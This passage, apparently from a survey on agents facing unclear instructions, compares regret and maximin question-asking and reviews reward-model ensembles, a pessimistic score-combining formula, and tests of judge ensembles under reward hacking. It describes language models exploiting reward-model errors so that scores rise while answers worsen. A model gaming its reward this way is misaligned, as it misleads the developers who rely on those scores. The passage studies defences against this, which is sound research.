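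An agent guided by maximin also starts with a plan to archive, but it asks how much archiving is worth. If it learns that archiving is worth at least 7, its guaranteed value rises from 4 to 7, but it still does not know whether deleting, the main alternative, would be better.

Regan and Boutilier tested the methods on random problems with 50 unknown rewards. The regret method found a provably optimal plan after fewer than 100 questions on average, even though the reward ranges still had 68% of their original total width. It even achieved higher worst-case values than the maximin methods, except at the start. In a task about sharing computing resources between servers, it asked questions about 12% of the 900 rewards, while the comparable maximin method asked questions about 68%.

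The regret method takes more computation. Exact solutions were practical only for small problems, but a faster approximation had an average error well under 10%.

This work bears directly on unclear instructions, because the agent is uncertain about the user's goals and asks questions to learn them. It supports keeping a set of possible goals but counts against using maximin to choose the questions. It also relies on simulated users who always answer truthfully. Real people would struggle to say whether deleting a folder is worth at least −45. Regan and Boutilier suggest asking them to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble instead.

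### Sets of reward models

Developers of language models usually collect people's choices between pairs of answers rather than asking them to put numbers on outcomes. They train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, then train the language model to get high scores from it. If this training goes too far, the language model learns to exploit the reward model's errors, so its scores rise while its answers get worse, a problem called reward over-optimization. One defence is to train several reward models and use the lowest score any of them gives.

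*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reported no over-optimization when a program generated many answers, rated each by the lowest score any reward model gave it, and kept the one with the highest rating. Using the average score also helped, but it led to over-optimization when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. When reinforcement learning changed the language model itself, the lowest-score rule reduced over-optimization but eliminated it only in combination with a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

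Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that sets of reward models worked better when the models in a set had differed since pretraining, the first stage of training. Some exploits still succeeded because all the models in a set made similar errors.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that several ways of combining the scores come from one formula:

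combined score = −β log(average of e^(−r/β))

Here r is the score from each reward model, and a smaller β means more pessimism. The calculation is the same as in the smooth model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, with their aversion parameter α equal to 1/β. The result approaches the ordinary average as β grows and the lowest score as β approaches 0. For values of β in between, developers often approximate the result by subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the reward models from the average.

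For example, suppose eight reward models give a suspicious answer a score of 8 and two give it a score of 2.

| β | Formula | Average minus a penalty for disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 6.80 | 6.80 |
| 5 | 6.09 | 6.16 |
| 1 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| 0.5 | 2.80 | 0.40 |
| Close to 0 | 2.00 | Falls without limit |

If all ten models gave a plainer answer a score of 6, the suspicious answer would win at β = 5 and lose at β = 1. At β = 0.5, the approximation is below the lowest score any model gave, so it is too pessimistic. Hahami and colleagues consider the lowest score appropriate when a reward model could be arbitrarily wrong. They also explain why using it can do worse than using the average when the models are few or similar, because it ignores every other score. Their paper is theoretical and does not test the formula in training.

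A newer experiment found little advantage in selecting answers by their lowest score instead of their average score. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and used five reward models as judges to select one answer per problem. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer. The best single judge selected a correct answer for 7.5% of all 120 problems, the average of the five judges for 10.0%, and the lowest score for 10.8%, but the difference between the last two was well within the margin of error. The scores also overstated the quality of the selected answers more under the lowest-score rule than under averaging. Using several judges did help, since all five together selected correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average.

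This small test covered only one task, but it suggests that much of the benefit comes from having several models, whether or not the system plans for the worst one. The evidence is also only partly about instructions, because a reward model predicts which answers people tend to prefer, and that may not reveal what a particular user meant by "clear out".

### Who chooses the set, and what it misses

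A designer can derive the set from data. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) plans for the worst reward function in a confidence region around the one that best fits people's choices. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the lowest reward implied by any language model in an ensemble. These methods make the set less arbitrary, but the designer still has to choose the confidence level or the number of models. The confidence region also depends on rewards being a linear function of certain features of the text, and a user's real goals may not fit that form.

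Errors that all the judges share are harder to deal with. Afrin and Shihab estimate that four judges in another of their tests reduced error only about as much as one and a half independent judges would have. They also prove that no one can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. If every judge gives confident-sounding answers 2 points too many, the scores are the same as if those answers really were 2 points better. Disagreement between the judges reflects only the errors they do not share, so judges who all agree can still be wrong.

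Detecting an error shared by all the models in a set requires evidence from outside the set, such as an exact check of a mathematical answer. When an instruction is unclear, the user can provide that evidence. But an agent that asks only when its models disagree will not ask when they all make the same mistake, even if it plans for the worst model in the set.
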